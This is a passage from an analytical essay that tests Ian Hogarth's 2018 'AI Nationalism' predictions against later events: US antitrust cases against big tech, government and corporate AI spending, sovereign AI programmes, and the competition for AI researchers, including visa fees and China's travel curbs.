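Hogarth's clearest prediction was that the US government would bring no antitrust cases against Google or Amazon, because "for now" it would care more about competing with China. Antitrust law forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means, and a court can change the contracts of a company that violates it or break the company up. Hogarth quoted Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an April 2018 Senate hearing, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

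The US government went on to sue all three companies:

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | 20 October 2020 | August 2024: Google illegally maintained a monopoly | September 2025: limits on contracts and compulsory data-sharing, but no break-up; both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| Meta, then called Facebook | 9 December 2020 | November 2025: the government failed to prove a current monopoly | No remedy; the government appealed in January 2026 |
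| Google, advertising technology | 24 January 2023 | April 2025: illegal monopolies in two markets | Closing arguments on the remedy in November 2025 |
| Amazon | 26 September 2023 | None before trial | Trial scheduled for February 2027 |

Under Trump's first administration, the Justice Department sued Google over search and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook. Under Biden, the Justice Department sued Google over advertising technology and the FTC sued Amazon. Trump's second administration continued all four cases.

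The search case concerned the payments Google makes to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals illegally kept rivals from reaching enough users to compete. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, but banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The ban also covers the distribution of Google's AI assistant, Gemini, so the case affects competition in AI.

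In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally dominated the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where advertisers bid for it. The government asked her to order the sale of the exchange. In the Amazon case, the government says the company punishes online sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pushes sellers to use its delivery services. Amazon denies that these practices harm competition.

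Meta won because the market had changed since it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The government said Meta's only important competitors were a few apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos, and that Meta therefore competed with YouTube and TikTok.

#### Did the China argument work?

Google and Meta both cited competition with China, the argument Hogarth expected to protect them. In April 2025, as the hearing on remedies in the search case began, Google wrote on its blog that the government's proposals would hold back American innovation in a global race with China. Meta complained that the government was trying to break up an American company while saving the Chinese-owned TikTok. The Trump administration did not drop either case.

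It is harder to tell whether concern about the AI race softened the government's demands. In November 2024 the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped this demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. By then Anthropic had made an argument about domestic competition, telling the court that a forced sale would harm it and benefit its larger competitors.

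AI influenced Mehta's remedy more than China did. He thought chatbots such as ChatGPT had started to put pressure on Google as older search engines never had, which made him cautious about imposing drastic changes. He also found that the government had gone too far in asking him to make Google sell Chrome, because Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal restrictions. The remedy addresses national security mainly through a condition on who may receive Google's data, which would probably exclude Chinese search companies.

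TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, helped Meta in a way Hogarth did not expect, because its success with American users was evidence that Meta faced real competition. Boasberg did not need to consider whether a break-up would strengthen China.

The US government has been more protective of these companies abroad. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, Trump threatened to retaliate with trade measures, even though his Justice Department was pursuing Google over much the same conduct. Hogarth's essay quotes the oil historian Daniel Yergin, who described "two contradictory, even schizophrenic" American policies towards big oil companies, with the government championing them abroad at some times and attacking their power at home at others. That description fits the treatment of Google better than Hogarth's own prediction does, although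 in Google's case the government did both at the same time.

### Verdict on antitrust

The prediction that the US government would not take antitrust action against Google and Amazon did not come true. Hogarth qualified it with "for now", but the first case against Google came only 28 months after the essay. He was extrapolating from June 2018, when the government had no antitrust case against either company and the Federal Trade Commission had closed an investigation of Google's search business five years earlier.

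His prediction and his reasoning were both wrong. The US government did become much more concerned about China, but that did not stop it from acting against its own technology companies. In 2020 the Trump administration both cut Huawei off from TSMC and sued Google under antitrust law.

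## Public spending and sovereign AI

Besides restricting or owning AI companies, a government can pay for more AI. Hogarth thought public spending on AI was tiny in 2018 and would grow enormously once governments understood the stakes. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, which cost $25 billion in 2016 dollars, and he asked what would happen if Britain spent close to its defence budget on AI. If states moved on that scale, he wrote, investment in AI research and commercialisation could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level.

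### Ten times the money, mostly from companies

Hogarth gave no total for 2018. The closest figure in the essay is McKinsey's estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. Ten times that would be $200–300 billion a year, and a hundred times would be $2–3 trillion.

Investment has passed the lower figure. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts corporate AI investment at $582 billion in 2025. That total combines private funding, share offerings, takeovers and purchases of minority stakes, though a takeover changes who owns a company and does not necessarily pay for any new AI. It is 17 times the 2016 total in the same series, but only seven times the 2018 total.

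Spending on data centres is better evidence of new capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. The annual figure is nearly three times that of two years before, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Some of this money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but if only half of it goes on AI, that is still at least 12 times McKinsey's estimate. Adding these sums to the $582 billion would count some money twice, because AI start-ups pass much of what they raise to cloud companies, which spend it on data centres.

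Public spending also grew quickly, from a very low base:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment worldwide, from 2016 | $34 billion | $582 billion (2025) | 17 |
| Corporate AI investment worldwide, from 2018 | $80 billion | $582 billion (2025) | 7 |
| US public contracts and grants for AI, from 2018 | $0.5 billion | $5.9 billion (2024) | 12 |
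| European public contracts for AI, from 2018 | $0.08 billion | $1.25 billion (2024) | About 15 |

The public spending figures come from the same *AI Index Report 2026*, and they are rough. The European ones leave out grants and often record the maximum value of a contract instead of what the government paid. Other counts show slower growth. Hogarth put American spending on unclassified AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016, and Aaronson estimates $3.1 billion for 2024, less than three times as much.

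On any of these counts, nearly all the money came from companies that expected to profit from it. The US government's $5.9 billion is less than 1% of what the four technology companies expect to spend in 2026. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, expects to spend at least $135 billion, more than twice the British defence budget that Hogarth had in mind.

China is the main exception. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run investment funds in China, called government guidance funds, invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is about nine times what the United States spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, though the Chinese figure covers a longer period and the government hopes to recover some of the money. In March 2025 China announced another state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies.

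Some of the nominally private money also comes from states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was a founding investor in Stargate, a joint venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. In March 2024 Saudi Arabia planned to invest $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund in AI developers at home and abroad, according to Aaronson.

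### Could a smaller country match the leaders?

Hogarth's claim that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete with the United States and China rested on a bill for computing in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is still a plausible price for training one large model. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, on H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed:

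10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2–3 an hour, this costs $140–210 million. Any of Hogarth's four countries could afford it.

Besides the final training run, an AI developer needs computing power for many earlier experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic about $7 billion, according to estimates that Stanford HAI reproduces. Private investors put a combined $15.9 billion into AI companies in Hogarth's four countries (Germany, Singapore, Britain and Canada) that year, slightly less than the estimate for OpenAI's computing alone.

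Future computing bills will be higher. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Data centre capacity is commonly measured in electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The contract works out at about $13 billion per gigawatt per year.

A rich government could still pay such a bill if it gave AI the priority Hogarth imagined, but it would be harder to keep paying. By early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, which covered part of their costs. Mistral, the French company that Europe treats as its champion, was bringing in about $400 million a year. A state laboratory with few customers would depend on taxpayers for almost everything, including replacement chips every few years.

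Matching the leaders is also harder than having a good model. A country can build on open-weight models that someone else has paid for, and it needs far less money if it can accept being some months behind. But Hogarth was writing about competing "head to head", and the cost of computing has weakened his case for that.

### The layers of sovereign AI

Unable to outspend the largest companies, most governments have pursued a different aim, which is to depend on them less. They call it sovereign AI. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes a strong version, in which everything AI needs comes from within the country, from a weak one, in which trusted allies control some of it. Control of each layer brings a different benefit:

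| Layer | What control of it gives a state | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power for data centres even if a neighbour cuts supplies | Grid connections, generating capacity and cooling water |
| Chips | Freedom to expand without a foreign licence | A few companies design and make the best ones |
| Data centres | A say in whose work runs first, and service during a dispute | High cost, and often a foreign operator |
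| Data | Models that know the local language, law and public records | Much less text exists in most languages than in English |
| Models | A system that nobody abroad can withdraw or alter | Models soon fall behind unless developers keep improving them |
| Staff | The ability to build, repair and check systems | The best researchers are few and can move abroad |
| Law | Power to set rules and punish those who break them | Foreign law may apply to the same company |

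These benefits differ most in how soon a country would feel their loss. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access within hours. A country with the parameters of a comparable model in its own data centre would have been unaffected. If it then lost access to new chips, the chips it already had would keep working for years. Governments that mainly fear a sudden cut-off therefore need a usable model and somewhere to run it far more urgently than a chip factory.

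Tugendhat and Ahlberg set a much higher standard. They define sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate and secure the most advanced systems without outside permission or dependence, and think only the United States and China have the necessary talent, energy and money. By a strict reading of their definition, not even these two countries have sovereign AI, because American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and Chinese companies still want American chips.

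A more useful question is which dependencies a country can tolerate. Brookings (2026) finds choke points from minerals and energy to applications, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its dependencies at each layer, finds additional suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that rules need some material backing, because whoever controls the computers can ignore the rules when they matter most. It proposes that countries other than the United States and China share just enough computing power to fall back on. That seems a sensible minimum, provided the partners agree beforehand who can use it in an emergency.

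Spending may change energy supply more slowly than any other layer of AI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a region with a weak grid or too little water cannot make up for it with good software. Frazier lists France among the countries short of energy for AI, which is odd, because France exports a lot of nuclear electricity and advertises this to data-centre investors. The Gulf states are also rich in energy, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily on power generation for AI.

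### What governments have built

Five programmes outside Britain show the range:

| Programme | Public money | Computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | An agreement with Nvidia in October 2025 for over 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government | Open-weight models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage |
| India | 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years from 2024 | More than 38,000 chips for rent at subsidised prices by late 2025 | A 105-billion-parameter model from Sarvam AI, February 2026 |
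| European Union | A €20 billion fund, announced in 2025, for AI "gigafactories" | The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips | EuroLLM, a family of small models covering all 24 official languages |
| Canada | C$2 billion announced in 2024, and new support in the November 2026 budget | 500 megawatts planned | No state model; the private company Cohere is the national favourite |
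| United Arab Emirates | Mostly investment through state-backed companies | American permission in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips | The Falcon series |

South Korea has the most direct test of whether a model is really domestic. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build models from scratch, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some at regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. The decision protected the programme's purpose, but it removed one of South Korea's most experienced developers because of a component that anyone can download for free. A government less concerned with independence might have let Naver stay and replace the component later.

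India has concentrated on access to computing power. In the AI Now Institute's 2024 collection, Jyoti Panday and Mila Samdub describe an earlier public system, AIRAWAT, that was tiny compared with those of the large technology companies. Indian start-ups still wanted to use it because it was cheap and computing power was scarce. India and Japan both built central facilities instead of renting from Amazon or Microsoft. This kind of programme can help a company with no prospect of overtaking OpenAI to make, for example, a speech-recognition system for Tamil.

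Europe and Central Asia had 44 publicly backed AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, according to Stanford HAI. Only China had more, with 85. North America had 41 and South Asia had two. The number of machines is a poor measure of their computing power, and scientists also use many of them for work such as climate modelling. JUPITER's 24,000 chips make it one of Europe's most powerful computers, but the Commission wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000.

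Canada's latest plan would be large for a publicly funded project. The November 2026 budget proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026). Renting that much at the price OpenAI agreed with Oracle would cost nearly $7 billion a year, so private companies will presumably have to pay for most of it. OpenAI's contract is for nine times as much capacity. Canada's plan has a more modest aim, since smaller start-ups are losing out to bigger customers for computing power, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*.

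### A domestic data centre with a foreign operator

All five programmes rely on American chips. Many countries also rely on American companies to run their data centres. A state can claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores in any country. A data centre that Microsoft operates in Frankfurt is therefore subject to both German and American law.

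In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this is. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They recorded who operated each one and used the amount invested to approximate computing power, since few projects publish how many chips they use.

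American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%. By value, Chinese companies operated 5% of all projects and almost none of those with a reported AI use. Chinese projects often go unreported, so China's true shares are probably higher. Companies from the host country operated only 11% of projects by value.

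Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the projects in the table above. If the projects without an identified operator resemble the others, the American share is closer to three-quarters. If they mostly belong to local companies that attracted little press coverage, it is about half. Either way, building a data centre at home does not guarantee control of it.

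Most countries have even less. Researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, worldwide, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 had AI chips, in only 33 countries. Just 24 countries had the equipment to train models.

The European Union wants to deal with foreign operators through rules on who may handle sensitive work. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. This approach is cheaper than replacing every American data centre, and it directs Europe's limited capacity to the work where a foreign court order would do the most harm.

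#### Buying sovereignty from Nvidia

Companies now sell sovereign AI as a product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and Nvidia has sold equipment for it in countries from Denmark to Thailand. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* calls this business "sovereignty as a service". Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell sovereign AI products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that such products can give a country more control over its computers, data and locally run models, but often shift its dependence rather than end it.

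*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this market with the fight for sovereign oil. Hogarth also used oil as a parallel. The comparison is limited because the oil fields that countries took over in the 1970s lasted for decades, while a country that buys Nvidia chips has to go back to the seller for new ones within a few years.

### Dependents of America or China?

Kai-Fu Lee warned that AI would destroy jobs in most countries while its profits went to American and Chinese companies. Other governments, unable to tax those profits to support people out of work, would accept welfare subsidies from America or China and in return let the AI companies go on profiting from their citizens. Hogarth quoted the warning and called this arrangement "tantamount to a new kind of colonialism".

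The outcome Lee predicted has not happened. No government depends on AI subsidies from Washington or Beijing, and large-scale job losses had not appeared in overall employment figures when Stanford HAI published its report. Lee also assumed that AI's producers would get most of its benefit. Stanford HAI cites research that values generative AI at $172 billion a year to American users, far more than its American revenues, and an older estimate that innovators capture only about 3% of the total benefit of a major technology. If that holds for AI, a country can gain a great deal from models it did not build. More than half of people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States.

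Lee was more accurate about taxes. Canada, one of the richest of the smaller countries, planned a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenues, and American companies would have paid most of it. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. Lee thought smaller countries would be unable to keep this kind of tax, though Canada's was not specifically on AI.

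US policy now promotes other countries' dependence on American AI. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages that combine American chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications, with diplomatic and financial help from the government. One aim is to reduce the world's reliance on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers get a working system quickly, but American suppliers then control nearly every layer of it. Stanford HAI notes a February 2026 Reuters report that the US government had also told its diplomats to oppose other countries' data sovereignty initiatives.

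The Gulf deals show both the pressure to choose a side and how a rich country can bargain. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and gave up its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is much like the client relationship that interested Matt Clifford in Hogarth's essay. But the Emirates also secured plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, larger than any in Europe, and became an important investor in American AI. In the AI Now collection, Islam Al Khatib calls the region an unavoidable partner for anyone raising very large sums for computing. So each side depends on the other, at least while American companies need outside money and electricity.

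Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where the only recorded investment by a foreign power's operators came from Chinese companies, and 26 where it came from American ones. The eight were mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. China's open-weight models reach much further. They are free, and Beijing cannot withdraw a copy once a government has it. China could stop releasing new versions, and a model may reflect its developer's censorship, but relying on one creates less dependence than subscribing to an American model.

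Buyers also benefit from having two suppliers. Hogarth's example of the new colonialism was Zimbabwe's agreement with the Chinese company CloudWalk. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, whose founder is Zimbabwean, announced a partnership with Nvidia to build Africa's first "AI factory". Countries can also run a free Chinese model on American chips, an option missing from Lee's choice between two parent nations.

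### Is sovereign AI worth the money?

Supporters can point to the AI Diffusion Rule, the June 2026 directive and the chip rules of November 2026 to show that access to AI depends on decisions in Washington. A country with computers, skilled staff and an adequate model of its own is less vulnerable to the next such decision and has a better negotiating position. It can also serve people the market neglects. Frazier points out that models perform markedly worse in languages such as Thai and Punjabi, and local developers have more reason to fix this than those in California.

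Aaronson objects that policies that favour domestic AI can damage trade and trust, and may not help the country that adopts them. Her best example is data localisation, which requires companies to store certain data inside the country. Complying is expensive, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost over far more customers than a local cloud company. A rule meant to protect national control can therefore strengthen the foreign companies it targets. Governments have adopted many such rules, including 77 in East Asia and the Pacific by 2024 and 71 in sub-Saharan Africa.

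She is less certain about innovation. One study she cites found that Chinese competition made European companies more innovative, while another found that it reduced innovation in the United States, so shielding local companies could help or hurt innovation. Her objection applies much more strongly to programmes that exclude foreigners than to public spending itself. Giving an Indian start-up cheap access to chips, for example, does little harm to anyone in Brazil.

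The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who benefits at home. Kak argues that public money for AI tends to go to the companies that already dominate the field, because they sell the chips and cloud services that every programme needs. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, meant to widen access for academics, relies partly on resources that AI companies donate. Her collection also asks why AI should come first at all, and whether a government should spend on educational software before school lunches. That is a good question, but it does not settle the matter, and nor does the dominance of a few suppliers. Hospitals also buy most of their scanners from a few large companies, and patients still benefit.

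Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, asked in a 2024 article for whom the European Union wants AI sovereignty, to what end and to whose benefit. A state can gain control over AI without giving its citizens any. A national facial recognition system, trained on local data in a local data centre, would be fully sovereign but could leave people less free than an American chatbot does. Frazier has a similar worry about defence. He expects governments that treat AI as a strategic asset to put the army's needs ahead of health care, and suggests that they commit a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, to independent funds for civilian uses.

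These objections do not rule out the modest version of sovereign AI, in which a country keeps some computing power for emergencies, trains people who understand the technology and pays for models in its own languages. They are strong objections to the expensive version. A government that spends billions on Nvidia chips to be independent still depends on Nvidia, and it will often have bought the chips instead of getting its hospitals and small businesses to use AI well.

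### Verdict on spending and dependence

Hogarth correctly predicted that governments would spend far more on AI, although none of those he discussed spent nearly as much on it as on defence. The trend was already visible in June 2018 from the spending plans governments had made that spring.

"AI Nationalism" suggested that total AI investment could grow 10 to 100 times. Investment has passed ten times the 2016 figure the essay cited, but companies drove the increase, rather than states as the essay expected. That trend was visible at the time, since corporate AI investment was already rising by about half each year.

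"AI Nationalism" claimed that smaller states could "in theory" compete head to head with the United States and China. That did not come true. Such states can still afford a single training run, but none of the four countries the essay named has a domestically owned developer that rivals the leaders. There was no trend in that direction in 2018 either, when the essay noted that only America and China had AI champions.

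Lee's forecast, which Hogarth endorsed, partly came true. Most countries depend on American or Chinese AI, and the United States has used that dependence to get what it wants, but the economic ruin he predicted, and the welfare payments that would follow, have not appeared. The dependence was already visible in June 2018, when the seven companies that dominated AI were all American or Chinese.

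## Competition for AI researchers

Hogarth thought some smaller countries already had one real strength in AI, their researchers. He estimated that about 700 people could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and that perhaps 70,000 more could understand their work and help turn it into products. He gave no source for either number, so they are probably rough orders of magnitude. If so few people can do leading research, a state gains a lot by attracting a few dozen of them, and he predicted that states would try harder to do so.

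Hogarth was unsure whether so few people mattered. AI progress might depend on a handful of exceptional scientists, as the design of the atomic bomb did. That would help countries with outstanding laboratories, and he wrote that Britain and Canada "punch massively above their weight". Or a country might just need many competent engineers, mathematicians and physicists, which would favour the largest developed countries, above all the United States and China.

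### Where the leading researchers work

The best data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to their origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the study for 2022. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026, applied the same method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

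| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

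The 38% figure comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. By 2025, American institutions had about as many authors with first degrees from China as from the United States.

These figures probably exaggerate China's gains. As The Economist points out, Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work for companies that now publish little. Someone who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the sample while still doing AI research in America. The article's projection that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 has the same weakness.

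#### Are Chinese researchers leaving America?

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) avoided this problem by following individuals. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers from China who worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate stayed long term, so years of political tension had apparently changed little for this group.

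Newer researchers seem more likely to return to China. The Economist found that among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, though the 28% may be too high because it misses people who joined secretive American companies. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that America has kept most of its established Chinese researchers, because they followed people who were already there by 2019, while the 2025 sample includes recent graduates. Fewer young Chinese researchers are also coming to America.

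### A few scientists or many engineers?

None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* concludes more generally that people who never left the country are building China's most advanced AI. This is good evidence for the second of Hogarth's possibilities, since China trains so many technical graduates. About two-fifths of its university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share.

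Building a leading model also takes more people than Hogarth's smaller number, 700, suggests. OpenAI alone credited 483 people with contributing to GPT-5, more than two-thirds of that number, though some of them worked in marketing or design.

However, a few researchers who returned to China have made a great difference. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models in the world, and many American start-ups build on them. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

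The two possibilities are hard to separate, because a country that trains a huge number of engineers will also produce more exceptional ones. Britain and Canada are a better test, because they should have done very well if a few scientists were enough. In The Economist's ranking of countries, Britain has 230 top researchers and Canada 140, against 1,810 in the United States and 2,152 in China. Britain and Canada each have a little over three per million people, about twice China's rate but well below America's. Singapore, with 157, has about 26 per million. None of these smaller countries has a domestically owned developer that rivals the leaders.

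On balance, the evidence suggests that countries benefit more from a large body of engineers than from a few brilliant researchers. But a company that already has money, chips and hundreds of good engineers can still gain a great deal from one more brilliant researcher.

### How states attract researchers

China began its best-known recruitment programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008. It offered scientists abroad money and laboratories. American investigators came to see it as a way of taking technology, and China stopped advertising it. A successor, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. In 2023 Reuters reported that it also paid signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan.

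Since October 2025, China has also offered a K visa for young foreigners with science and technology degrees, who can apply without a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa took effect less than two weeks after the United States announced a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas. The timing was a coincidence, since China had announced the K visa in August, but it made the contrast between the two policies more noticeable.

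Other governments have offered their own schemes:

| Government | Date | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | February 2020 | Global Talent visa, with no annual limit and no need for a job offer |
| United Kingdom | June 2025 | £54 million over five years to bring in 60–80 researchers |
| Canada | July 2023 | 10,000 work permits for people with American skilled-worker visas, which applicants used up within two days |
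| Canada | November 2025 | C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers |
| European Union | May 2025 | €500 million over three years to attract scientists |

Most of these schemes cover science in general, so they aren't purely a response to competition over AI. Canada openly intended its 2023 permits to draw skilled workers away from the United States, and the European money came soon after the Trump administration cut American research funding.

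#### State salaries and company pay

Governments cannot match what companies pay. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, for about $250 million over four years. That is more than $60 million a year, or roughly 600 times the Qiming salary. Britain's £54 million fund would have paid him for little more than a year. Hardly anyone gets such an offer, but less famous researchers at the leading companies also earn far more than professors.

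Of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in America, 41 now work for companies, more than half of them at seven technology giants. Another 40 are professors, so pay isn't the only thing that matters to these researchers. Early-career researchers who had moved back to China, or between the two countries, told The Economist that they valued a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families.

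Visa rules are probably a state's strongest tool in competing for AI researchers, because a company cannot buy someone permission to live in a country. State salaries are probably a weak tool, except for researchers who want an academic career.

### How states hold researchers or keep them out

Hogarth named six nuclear scientists to show how small the pool of essential people could be. Fascist governments in Germany and Italy had driven out four of them, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Emilio Segrè and Otto Frisch, who went on to work on the American bomb. The example shows that a state can lose a contest for talent by how it treats its own scientists, but Hogarth wrote about attracting talent and hardly mentioned keeping or excluding it.

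China has tried to stop its AI researchers from leaving. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned AI leaders in 2025 against travelling to the United States, though there was no formal ban. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that America might detain them as bargaining chips.

By May 2026 China had tightened its travel limits, and some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, so the number of people affected is unclear. China also reportedly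 barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country that spring. The clearest public evidence of the limits is China's new investment rules, in force since 1 July, which restrict sending technical staff abroad, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains.

These limits may make it harder for China to recruit researchers, because a Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether they could leave China again.

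The United States has mostly tried to keep people out. On 11 June 2018, two days before Hogarth's essay, it began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics to one-year visas. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against some academics. Many of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the campaign in 2022. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

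#### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreigner with specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and technology companies use it the most, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 85,000 new visas a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Jobs at universities do not count towards the limit.

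On 19 September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers coming from abroad. The government could waive the fee in the national interest, but only in "extraordinarily rare" cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, finding that Congress had given the president broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners (Jackson Lewis, *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*). In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed. In September Trump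 nevertheless extended the order imposing it until 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

The administration also prepared a second fee with a different legal basis. Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal published in August, divides part of the government's immigration costs by the yearly number of visas:

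$8,777,488,035 ÷ 85,000 ≈ $103,265

The calculation assumes that employers would still fill every place at that price. Unlike the first fee, the new one would also cover people already in the country, such as foreign students who have just graduated. If the courts revived the first fee, some employers would owe both, a total of $203,265 for one worker.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), officials are also considering a $100,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates of American universities work after their studies. This fee could do more damage to AI than the H-1B fees, because so many of America's foreign AI researchers first came as students.

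### Why would a country in a race turn researchers away?

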